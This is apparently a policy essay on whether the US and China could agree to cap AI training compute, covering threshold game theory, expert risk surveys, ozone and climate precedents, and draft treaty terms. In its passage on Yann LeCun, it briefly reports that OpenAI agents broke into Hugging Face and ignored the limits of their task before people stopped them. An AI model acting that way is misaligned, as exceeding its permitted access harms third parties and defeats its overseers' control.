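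Experiments with real money support the theory. Barrett describes an earlier one by Milinski and colleagues, in which six students received €40 each and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept what they had left. If it didn't, they had a 90 percent chance of losing it all. Only five of the ten groups succeeded, although each student would have kept a guaranteed €20 if everyone had paid €2 every round, compared with an expected €4 if nobody had paid anything. The students knew the target but weren't allowed to talk, and Barrett thinks the ban on talking is almost surely why half the groups failed.

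In 2012, Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg designed an experiment around a modified version of Barrett's model, and he reports that the results strongly supported his conclusions. A later review, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describes the same pattern across several experiments. Groups coordinated well and stayed on the safe side of the threshold when they knew where it was. Those that didn't know almost always failed, though they still cooperated more than groups that faced no threshold.

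AI looks more like the uncertain case, since nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take. Suppose both governments accept that building such a system would do each of them 2 units of harm and bring the builder 1 unit of benefit. Either might still train a model slightly larger than the last, gaining 0.2 units while adding a twentieth of the danger, which does it 0.1 units of harm. That step leaves the government better off, and the next one may look just as attractive. An agreed limit on training runs gives inspectors a clear threshold to check, but crossing it slightly wouldn't sharply increase the danger, so fear of catastrophe alone wouldn't keep a government within it.

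The main reason to be more hopeful about AI than about the climate is that fewer countries are involved. In Barrett's model, uncertainty about the threshold multiplies the X needed for unenforced restraint by roughly the number of countries, which is why X rises about twentyfold in the table. With two countries, it would only about double. Barrett also finds that when the threshold is known, a treaty among three or fewer countries can sustain full cooperation even where fear of the catastrophe wouldn't be enough. These results depend on his equations, but the reason for them is general. In a small group, each member bears a large share of the damage it does. That advantage would shrink as algorithmic progress and cheaper chips allowed more countries to build dangerous systems, so a US–China agreement would be easiest to sustain while only those two can build them.

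## How far do experts agree on the danger, and do governments follow?

Fear of AI supports a limit on compute only if a government accepts three claims: that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, that the size of a training run tracks the danger well enough to set a legal limit, and that the danger is near enough to act on now. A researcher can accept any of these and reject the others. Experts agree most on the first claim and least on the second, which is the one a compute threshold depends on most.

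### Could advanced AI cause a catastrophe?

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading journals and conferences, and analysed 1,580 replies. The median researcher saw a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. In 2023 the median was 5 percent.

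A quarter of researchers put the risk at 1 percent or less and another quarter put it at 25 percent or more, which leads Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, to conclude that the field "can't agree on anything". But some of this disagreement hardly matters to a government. Suppose a government in the two-state game described earlier values what it could lose at 200. If it puts the risk at 1 percent, it should hold back only if it is at least 50 percent confident that its rival will too. At a risk of 10 percent it needs 5 percent confidence, and at 25 percent it needs 2 percent. The difference between 1 and 10 percent could decide whether a country holds back, while the difference between 10 and 25 probably wouldn't. Half of the researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more.

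The survey's questions may have pushed up the risk estimates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the previous round because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that researchers were randomly given different versions of the extinction question, and that every version had a median answer of 5 or 10 percent in 2023. That is a reasonable defence of the wording, but it doesn't show that the respondents were typical, and about nine in ten of the people invited did not reply. The survey probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research.

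Panels that forecast a narrower event give lower numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked its expert panel in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
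|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow case, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid case it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The same panel's estimate for 2100 is five times as high in the rapid case, so much of the disagreement about danger may be about how capable AI will become. People disagree less about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

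Governments have endorsed a cautious version of the claim. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union. The report treats loss of human control as a serious possibility but cautions that experts disagree widely about its likelihood, according to a summary by the legal blog Inside Privacy. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, said in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed not unreasonable. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", in the same interview, quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

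Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, rejects this reasoning. He argues that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, which humans got from evolution. He expects engineers to choose what their machines want, build limits into them and fix faults as they appear, as they did with jet engines. His argument depends on engineers being able to make a machine pursue the goals they choose, and having time to try again after the first serious failure. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are some evidence against his view, because they ignored the limits of their task. But people discovered the break-in, stopped the agents and could learn from the failure, which is how LeCun expects AI safety to improve.

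Researchers can also believe that a catastrophe is possible without it being their main worry. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their primary concern.

### Does the size of a training run track the danger?

There seems to be no large poll on this claim, so its support has to be judged from the technical arguments. Bigger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and a regulator can estimate a run's size before there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler made this case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but they defended a threshold only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They advised against using it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take.

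Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, was more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She pointed out that small models increasingly outperform much larger ones, and gave the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B and the older Falcon 180B. The usual approximation for training compute shows how a legal line would treat these two:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

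Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^23

Falcon 180B: 6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 4 × 10^24

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP. That limit would have allowed Llama and prohibited Falcon, although Hooker ranks Llama as the better model. Most of Llama's advantage comes from better training data and methods. As methods improve, more capable models can be trained under any fixed limit, and distillation from a stronger model has the same effect.

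Compute used after training creates another gap. A reasoning model does better on hard problems if it generates more text before it answers, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters that works through a million tokens on one problem uses 2 × 10^17 FLOP, a five-millionth of the proposed limit. Its user can make it far more capable while staying far below any training threshold. Regulators could count this use too, but they would then have to monitor every bank or hospital that runs a lot of ordinary AI.

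How much compute is dangerous also depends on the data a model is trained on. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Some of the experts most worried about AI now describe a danger that a training threshold would measure poorly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026) focuses on AI systems that speed up AI research through better software alone, so that capabilities could rise very quickly on chips companies already own. The paper recommends stronger reporting and auditing for companies selected by how good their systems are at AI research, and suggests more oversight of data centres that do this research.

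Compute could still be the right thing to control if AI research needs a lot of it. Chan and colleagues report limited evidence that software alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion if the compute used for experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the AI companies has the data to settle whether it does. If it does, limiting a company's total supply of chips would reduce the danger more than limiting any single training run.

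A compute threshold therefore has good support as a way to decide whom to inspect, but very little as a boundary between safe and dangerous models.

### Is the danger near enough to act on?

Forecasts of when machines will outperform people have moved earlier. In 2016, AI Impacts' respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date moved to 2047 in 2023 and to 2042 in the latest round. But when AI Impacts asked a similar question, when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. Because the dates depend so much on the wording, they can show a trend but shouldn't be used to set a deadline.

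Chan and colleagues have the most detailed argument for urgency, and an unusual list of authors. Hinton and Bengio signed it together with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They think that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and that this could compress years of progress into months. Whether it does depends largely on a number r, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research:

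- If r is below 1, new ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and progress fades.
- If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady pace.
- If r is above 1, each improvement produces the next one sooner, and progress accelerates.

Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Possible obstacles include shortages of compute and data, tasks that AI can't do, and training runs that take months. The evidence is preliminary and sometimes mixed, according to the paper.

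Others who study the same feedback disagree about it. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that truly runaway growth is harder to reach than recent models suggest, and that much depends on how long each cycle of improvement takes. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman accepts that some systems can already improve their own ability to make improvements, but denies that this demonstrates a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence (Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). By contrast, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, stated in the title of a November update that the explosion looks likely in 2027 "after all" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026)).

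LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubt that present methods will lead to human-level AI. LeCun argues that a model trained to predict text doesn't learn how the physical world works or how to plan in it, and that making the model larger won't help. Marcus has argued for years that such models fail unpredictably on problems unlike their training data. Many researchers share this doubt. In a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, 52 percent thought human-level AI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19 percent thought current methods were enough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In the same small poll, though, 64 percent found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

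Doubts about present methods are a weaker reason to wait than they were a few years ago. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, according to which AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. AI systems might help find the missing breakthrough, and a system can be good enough at hacking to be dangerous without matching people at everything else. Marcus himself signed the 2023 open letter requesting a six-month pause on the largest models, and he has called for an international agency for AI. He and Hinton disagree mostly about when AI will be powerful, and much less about whether governments should regulate it.

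Even researchers who see a serious danger disagree about slowing down. In the AI Impacts survey, 34 percent said a faster global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a slower pace and 29 percent chose the present one. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that AI research could soon accelerate so much that no one could understand or control the results, and that slowing down alone would put any company or country at too great a disadvantage.

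They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they didn't ask for a pause. People who disagree about when to slow down could all sign such a text, so it is good evidence that they want the option but little evidence that they want to use it. A more demanding letter from the Future of Life Institute, which anyone could sign, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. It has over 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety.

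### Does the agreement cross the Pacific?

Several of China's best-known AI scientists have signed the same warnings as Hinton and Bengio. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000, co-wrote the 2024 *Science* article "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" with Hinton, Bengio and two other senior figures from Tsinghua University, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan. Xue chairs the committee of experts that advises the Chinese government on AI governance. Yao and Zhang also contributed to the International AI Safety Report.

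The most specific joint statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" for AI. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or help someone build weapons of mass destruction. They also asked governments to register training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. Later meetings in Venice and Shanghai added calls for emergency planning and for ways to verify that developers respect such red lines. So at least some Chinese scientists support using compute as a filter, which is the most that Heim and Koessler support.

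It is harder to know how many of their colleagues agree, because the organisers invite people who already take the danger seriously, and the best-known Chinese participants come disproportionately from Tsinghua. There is even less sign of agreement on urgency. The September paper lists no Chinese affiliations for its authors, though they arranged a Chinese translation, and *Pacing the Frontier* appeals only to the US government.

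A body with more standing in both Washington and Beijing could help. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals and publish assessments of the evidence. The panel doesn't cover military uses and can't tell governments what to do. It could still give Beijing a way to accept a warning about AI that doesn't come from Americans, but in February 2026 the United States voted against appointing its members, which gives Washington a reason to ignore its findings.

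### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of governments acting on scientists' advice. It dealt with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would drift up to the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Sunlight there would split off their chlorine, which would destroy ozone in two steps:

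Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

ClO + O → Cl + O2

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so it can repeat the cycle many thousands of times.

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone above Antarctica was disappearing every spring. When diplomats met in Montreal two years later, scientists still disagreed about the cause of this ozone hole, and nobody had clearly measured a loss caused by CFCs over the rest of the world. The negotiators based their decisions on model predictions rather than on the hole. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Results from research flights, released two weeks later, tied the hole to chlorine. Firm scientific agreement therefore came after the treaty, and governments used it to go further, deciding in 1990 to end CFC use in rich countries by 2000.

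They could move early because the benefits far exceeded the costs. Scott Barrett, whose work on climate treaties appeared earlier, cites US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States didn't need to trust other countries to make cuts too, because the same cuts made alone would still have brought it benefits of about $1.4 trillion.

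Industry also came to support regulation. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and had fought it for years, but CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of the company's revenue. By 1986 American producers feared that Congress would restrict them and leave their European competitors alone, so they preferred an international rule to a national one. DuPont also expected to make substitutes that it could sell at a higher price. It publicly supported international limits in 1986, before it had replacements ready for every use, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs.

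The treaty also made staying out expensive. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Later they also had to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. They had to stop selling CFCs to non-members as well. The treaty could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together made up two thirds of world consumption, so a producer outside it could expect to lose most of its export market within a year after it took effect. South Korea, which had been expanding its production, joined in 1992 largely to protect its exports.

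Trade limits weren't enough to bring in China and India, the largest holdouts, which had big home markets and hundreds of millions of people without refrigerators. In 1990 the rich countries set up a fund to pay poorer members' extra costs. It started with $160 million for three years, with the total to rise to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every country has now joined the treaty.

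### Climate: agreement without action

Expert agreement does not determine how fast governments act. They moved more slowly on climate change than on ozone, even though experts agreed more strongly about climate change. The UN's climate panel has reported since 1990, and in 2021 it called human influence on warming unequivocal. Yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60 percent between 1990 and 2024.

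*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by Cass Sunstein, compares the Montreal and Kyoto protocols. It cites an estimate that the 1997 Kyoto Protocol would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it only $12 billion in benefits. Economists have since raised their estimates of climate damage, so that ratio may be too pessimistic, but American politicians also saw Kyoto as a bad deal. The Senate voted 95–0 in 1997 against any treaty that would bind the United States and exempt developing countries, and the country never ratified Kyoto. The protocol also set no limits on trade with countries that stayed out. The 2015 Paris Agreement got nearly every country to join by letting each choose its own target, with no penalty for missing it, and the United States has left it twice.

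Without agreement among scientists, neither problem would have reached diplomats. Governments then did more about ozone because it was cheap to fix, companies could sell the substitutes, and countries that stayed out of the treaty faced penalties.

### Where AI stands between the two

| | Ozone | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have to change | A few chemical companies | Almost everyone | A few AI developers and chipmakers |
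| What those companies would lose | A small share of revenue | The main business of whole industries | The main business of several companies |
| Substitutes | Available within a few years | Slow and costly at first | Weaker models for everyday work, nothing for a military lead |
| Evidence of harm | A measured hole | Measured warming | Incidents, tests and forecasts |
| Pressure on outsiders | Trade limits | Almost none | Chip controls, partly offset by Chinese production |

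AI is most like the ozone case in that only a few companies and countries matter. Its leading developers also have the same reason DuPont had to want a common rule. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that their chief executives increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary, but that none can slow down alone. DuPont, however, could replace CFCs with something more profitable. An AI company that stopped at a ceiling could keep selling its existing models, but its investors put in their money expecting much more than that.

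The costs look more like those of climate change, and there is also a military rivalry. Chips give Washington something like the Montreal Protocol's trade limits. But those limits ended for any country that joined, while China can't escape the American controls by agreeing to limit its own AI development. And because nobody knows where the danger starts, a country that cheats a little risks less than it would if the threshold were known.

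So far governments have reacted faster to what a particular model can do than to experts' probability estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June 2026, Washington suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute doesn't count the suspension because both models were already out, but it was close to the kind of restriction the panel had been asked about. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar abilities, according to Fortune (2026). These measures lasted weeks or months and applied to finished models, so they did not limit what the companies could train next.

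President Trump opposes a general slowdown and often says that "whoever wins AI, wins". Voters may move American policy more than scientists do. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of Americans said technology companies had done too little to prevent harm, and Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, as NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* reports. One Democratic bill, which has not become law, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes protections against AI's dangers. This would slow American companies but leave Chinese ones free to continue, which DuPont wanted an international treaty to prevent.

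## What would an agreement have to contain?

An agreement between the US and China to cap AI training would cover most of the world's AI computing power, but the computing power left out might still be enough to break the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that wherever there is enough computing power to break an agreement, some authority has to control it. Which countries must take part therefore depends on how low the agreement sets its limit.

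### Who has to take part

Published proposals differ by a factor of a thousand on how much computation a training run may use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would set the same limit and have governments prevent the development of autonomous AI that is smarter than people.

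The table shows how long a cluster of H100s would take to cross each limit if it calculated with 8-bit numbers at half its rated speed.

| Number of H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years |

An agreement with the higher limit could begin with a handful of states. To cross that limit within a year, a country would need about 30,000 H100s working together, and only the United States, China and the few other countries with very large data centres could do that. The lower limit would need nearly worldwide membership, because anyone with 1,000 H100s could break it in twelve days, and those chips cost about $30 million at 2025 prices.

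By Epoch AI's count, the United States and China have about 82 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022. The other 18 percent is at least 2.7 million H100-equivalents, more than China had at the end of 2025. American companies own some of these chips, and Congress could bind those companies wherever their data centres are. Scher and colleagues guess that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years.

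The countries that supply chips, memory and chipmaking machines must also take part, because even if they would never train a dangerous system themselves, they could equip someone who would. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would therefore have to join, and China is also a supplier.

### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. China claims the island as its territory and would object if Taiwan signed a treaty as a state, but an agreement can't leave Taiwan out. Under the rules that Scher and colleagues propose, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to anyone outside a member state. If Taiwan counted as an outsider, the Dutch company ASML would have to stop supplying machines to TSMC, Taiwan's main chipmaker. If Taiwan counted as part of China, Beijing would represent TSMC, which neither Taipei nor Washington would accept.

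Nuclear inspections offer a way around this. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

The three-way agreement dates from 1971, though, the year Taiwan lost China's seat at the United Nations, and IAEA inspectors were already working in Taiwan. Beijing only had to tolerate an existing arrangement, whereas it would have to approve a new one for AI. Taiwan's entry into the World Trade Organization is a more encouraging precedent, because Beijing accepted Taiwan joining in 2002 as a "separate customs territory".

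Taiwan presents other difficulties besides its status. In the MIRI draft, any transfer of equipment for making AI chips needs the consent of both the United States and China, so Beijing could block every new machine for TSMC. Taipei would also be reluctant to let Chinese officials inspect its most valuable factories. It would probably want inspectors from other countries and a written guarantee of supplies.

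### Four possible forms

A suppliers' group without China would be modelled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Seven countries founded that group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Members agree on which goods to control, and each government enforces the list through its own export licences. The group now has 48 members and has made building a nuclear bomb slower and more expensive.

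The Soviet Union was one of the seven founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so a country refused by the West couldn't easily turn to Moscow. A chip suppliers' group without China would lack that advantage, because China could supply itself and eventually other countries. The nuclear group has also made exceptions to its own rules. In 2008, under American pressure, it exempted India from a condition it applied to other buyers.

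A US-led group without China could preserve an American lead. It might also help to enforce a high ceiling on training compute, but not one as low as 10^24 FLOP. Running at a tenth of its rated speed, DeepSeek's planned Ascend data centre would need about two years to perform 10^27 FLOP.

**A US–China core.** The US and China could negotiate an agreement faster than fifty countries could, and they have the most AI development to stop. If both also refused to sell chips to countries that stayed out, those countries would struggle to build large new clusters. But the agreement wouldn't cover chips that others already own, and the refusal would work only if Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands cooperated. By itself, a bilateral agreement would probably gain the couple of years that Scher and colleagues estimate.

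**A coalition that admits China later.** Under this plan, the United States and its allies could begin immediately and let China join once it accepted the same rules. The NPT operated without China from 1970, when it took effect, until China joined in 1992. But China already had nuclear weapons in 1970, and the treaty's main purpose was to stop more countries from getting them. With AI, China would be the outsider most likely to do what the agreement forbids. If American companies stopped and China had a twenty-fifth of the computing power needed, the coalition would have roughly 16 to 22 months to bring China in, according to the earlier estimates.

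China might also refuse rules that it had no part in writing. It spent 15 years negotiating its entry into the world trade system, even though it badly wanted to join. China would be more likely to accept the coalition's rules if members stayed under the ceiling themselves from the first day, rather than restricting only China, and published the terms on which it could join.

**A universal treaty** could follow the model of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, and of the IAEA, whose inspectors monitor more than 700 declared nuclear sites. It would have more legitimacy than a deal between two powers and leave fewer places to evade the controls. But it would take years to negotiate, and every government would have a chance to weaken it. As better methods reduced the compute needed for a dangerous system, however, only a universal treaty would be enough.

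The best of these options seems to be a bilateral agreement that the chip suppliers join immediately and other countries can join on fixed terms. It gives up some initial legitimacy in exchange for speed.

Scher and colleagues outline how the two sides could reach an agreement in stages. The US and Chinese governments would begin with declarations and shared information. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and data centres, and notify each other before large training runs. After that, they would test inspection methods and negotiate binding limits. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 fits among the early stages.

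### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The NPT allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and prohibits all others from getting them. In return, the others receive access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will pursue disarmament. The strongest states had good reason to support this treaty because its main restrictions fell on others. An AI ceiling would restrict the strongest states most, which makes it fairer to other countries but harder for the US and China to accept.

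Physical differences also make limits on nuclear material easier to verify than limits on AI computing power. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Better engineering doesn't cut that amount by two-thirds every year, as it does the computing power needed for a given AI capability. Banks and hospitals also rely on AI chips, but not on plutonium.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is credited with keeping the number of nuclear states low, despite several failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea joined, withdrew and tested a weapon in 2006. A single failure may defeat the purpose of an AI agreement if the first dangerous system can do irreversible harm.

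### What the agreement limits

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and listed the thresholds in those that set them. Some proposals limit the speed of a cluster as well as the total size of a training run. In the table, 10^15 operations a second counts as one H100.

| Draft | Training banned above | Permission or monitoring above | Limit on clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | More than 16 H100s only in monitored sites |
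| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 100 H100s, ban above 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 1,000 H100s, ban above 100,000 |

A fourth draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), says that proposals often cite 10^25 FLOP as a ceiling, but doesn't argue for a particular number.

Limits on a cluster's speed matter because they give inspectors time. The largest cluster that *A Narrow Path* allows would take about three years to reach the amount of computation at which training is banned, while the largest that Aguirre's proposal allows would take four months. Under Aguirre's limits, a violator could finish a banned training run before governments had agreed on a response.

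The proposed training limits of 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP reflect different guesses about where the danger begins. Epoch speculatively estimates that OpenAI used about 6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, so the higher limit would allow a training run roughly 16 times as large. The lower limit would prohibit new models on the scale of DeepSeek's R1. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then in a little over six years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 10^27 today. Scher and colleagues defend their lower limit by arguing that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

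The agreement would let people keep using older models, including the 50 to 100 that already exceeded 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would stop developers from improving those models much. By the usual approximation, that is enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 170 billion more tokens. A company could therefore teach an old model about recent events but couldn't rebuild it. The agreement's technical body could also exempt larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

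### Registering the chips

Scher and colleagues' draft would require every member to report its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. A register would list each cluster's location and the type, number and, where possible, serial numbers of its chips. Members would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Owners could keep their chips, though owners of small clusters might have to move them into a shared, monitored building and use them remotely.

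The deadline looks optimistic. Under the draft's own timetable, authorities would find clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and clusters of more than 100 by day 100, but would have two years to find the smallest. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add a record of who holds each chip after it leaves the factory, and identity checks on people who rent large amounts of computing power.

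A register of existing chips soon becomes incomplete if factories keep making untracked ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only two of the eight proposals they compared include both caps on chip production and export controls on the machines that make chips. Scher and colleagues would track each new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and would stop production wherever such tracking is impossible.

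### Binding American companies

The main difference from the present controls is that a joint limit would restrict American developers too. In the MIRI draft, the same ban applies to every company in every member state. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP would also need written approval from two on-site inspectors, one representing the United States and the other China. A Chinese inspector could therefore block a medium-sized training run in California, and an American inspector could block one in Hangzhou.

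The president couldn't arrange this alone, because a formal treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate and binding private companies would require a new law. The MIRI draft cites two earlier laws of this kind, the 1998 act that made American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention and the changes to the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol. A president could sign a less formal agreement, but a successor could abandon it, as President Trump did with the Paris Agreement. China would therefore have good reason to insist on a US law before it stopped its own companies.

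### Lowering the threshold

If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, an agreement that held permitted models to a constant capability would have to lower the 10^24 limit to 10^22 in just over four years, and the 16-chip limit to less than one chip in under three. Governments would then have to police computers in ordinary offices and, before long, in homes.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the limit. The panel would follow a broad set of tests and lower the limit when a model matched an earlier one's performance with less compute. They point out that the European Union already lets its Commission update the threshold in the AI Act without a full vote of parliament.

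Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body change the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could therefore keep an outdated limit in place by doing nothing. A safer agreement would lower the limit every year unless both countries agreed to suspend the reduction.

Even a falling limit may not be enough, so the MIRI draft also restricts research. It would stop work on better training methods for general-purpose models, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on faster AI chips. Research on narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues admit that they dislike this part of the plan. But by one estimate, the transformer design alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, and another invention like it could suddenly make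 the limit obsolete.

### Rewards for restraint

The MIRI draft would normally let members buy AI chips from one another as long as inspectors tracked them. For China, this would end the ban on Nvidia's best chips, although the draft doesn't present it as a concession to Beijing.

Other clauses partly offset this. The US could still veto sales of EUV machines to China. The restrictions on chip research could freeze Huawei several years behind Nvidia, leaving China dependent on foreign chips that it would lose if it withdrew. That dependence would make the agreement more stable once China had joined, but it also gives China a strong reason not to join. A compromise might let Chinese companies catch up with existing chips while barring everyone from developing better ones.

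Countries with few chips need other rewards. *A Narrow Path* proposes an international laboratory where members would work together on safe AI. Members could also promise that anyone who later makes a fortune from a safe, very advanced system will share the money with those who held back. A government facing an election next year would probably prefer computing power now. An agreement would therefore have a much better chance of attracting these countries if it guaranteed them cheap access to monitored data centres.

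### Starting and leaving

Scher and colleagues count their deadlines from the day the agreement takes effect, but their draft has no article setting that day. The conditions for taking effect can hold up a treaty for decades. The treaty banning all nuclear tests dates from 1996 and still hasn't taken effect, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and several, including the United States and China, never have. The NPT needed ratification only by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any 40 other countries.

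An AI agreement could take effect once the United States, China, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea had ratified it and Taiwan had made a separate commitment. That would cover the main suppliers and about four fifths of the world's AI computing power. Each additional country required to ratify before the agreement took effect could delay it for everyone else.

Leaving would be much harder than leaving existing treaties. A country would have to give a year's notice, then hand over or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking machines. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found no real precedent for their stricter terms. A small country might comply under pressure, but it is very hard to imagine the United States or China dismantling its AI industry because it had left a treaty.

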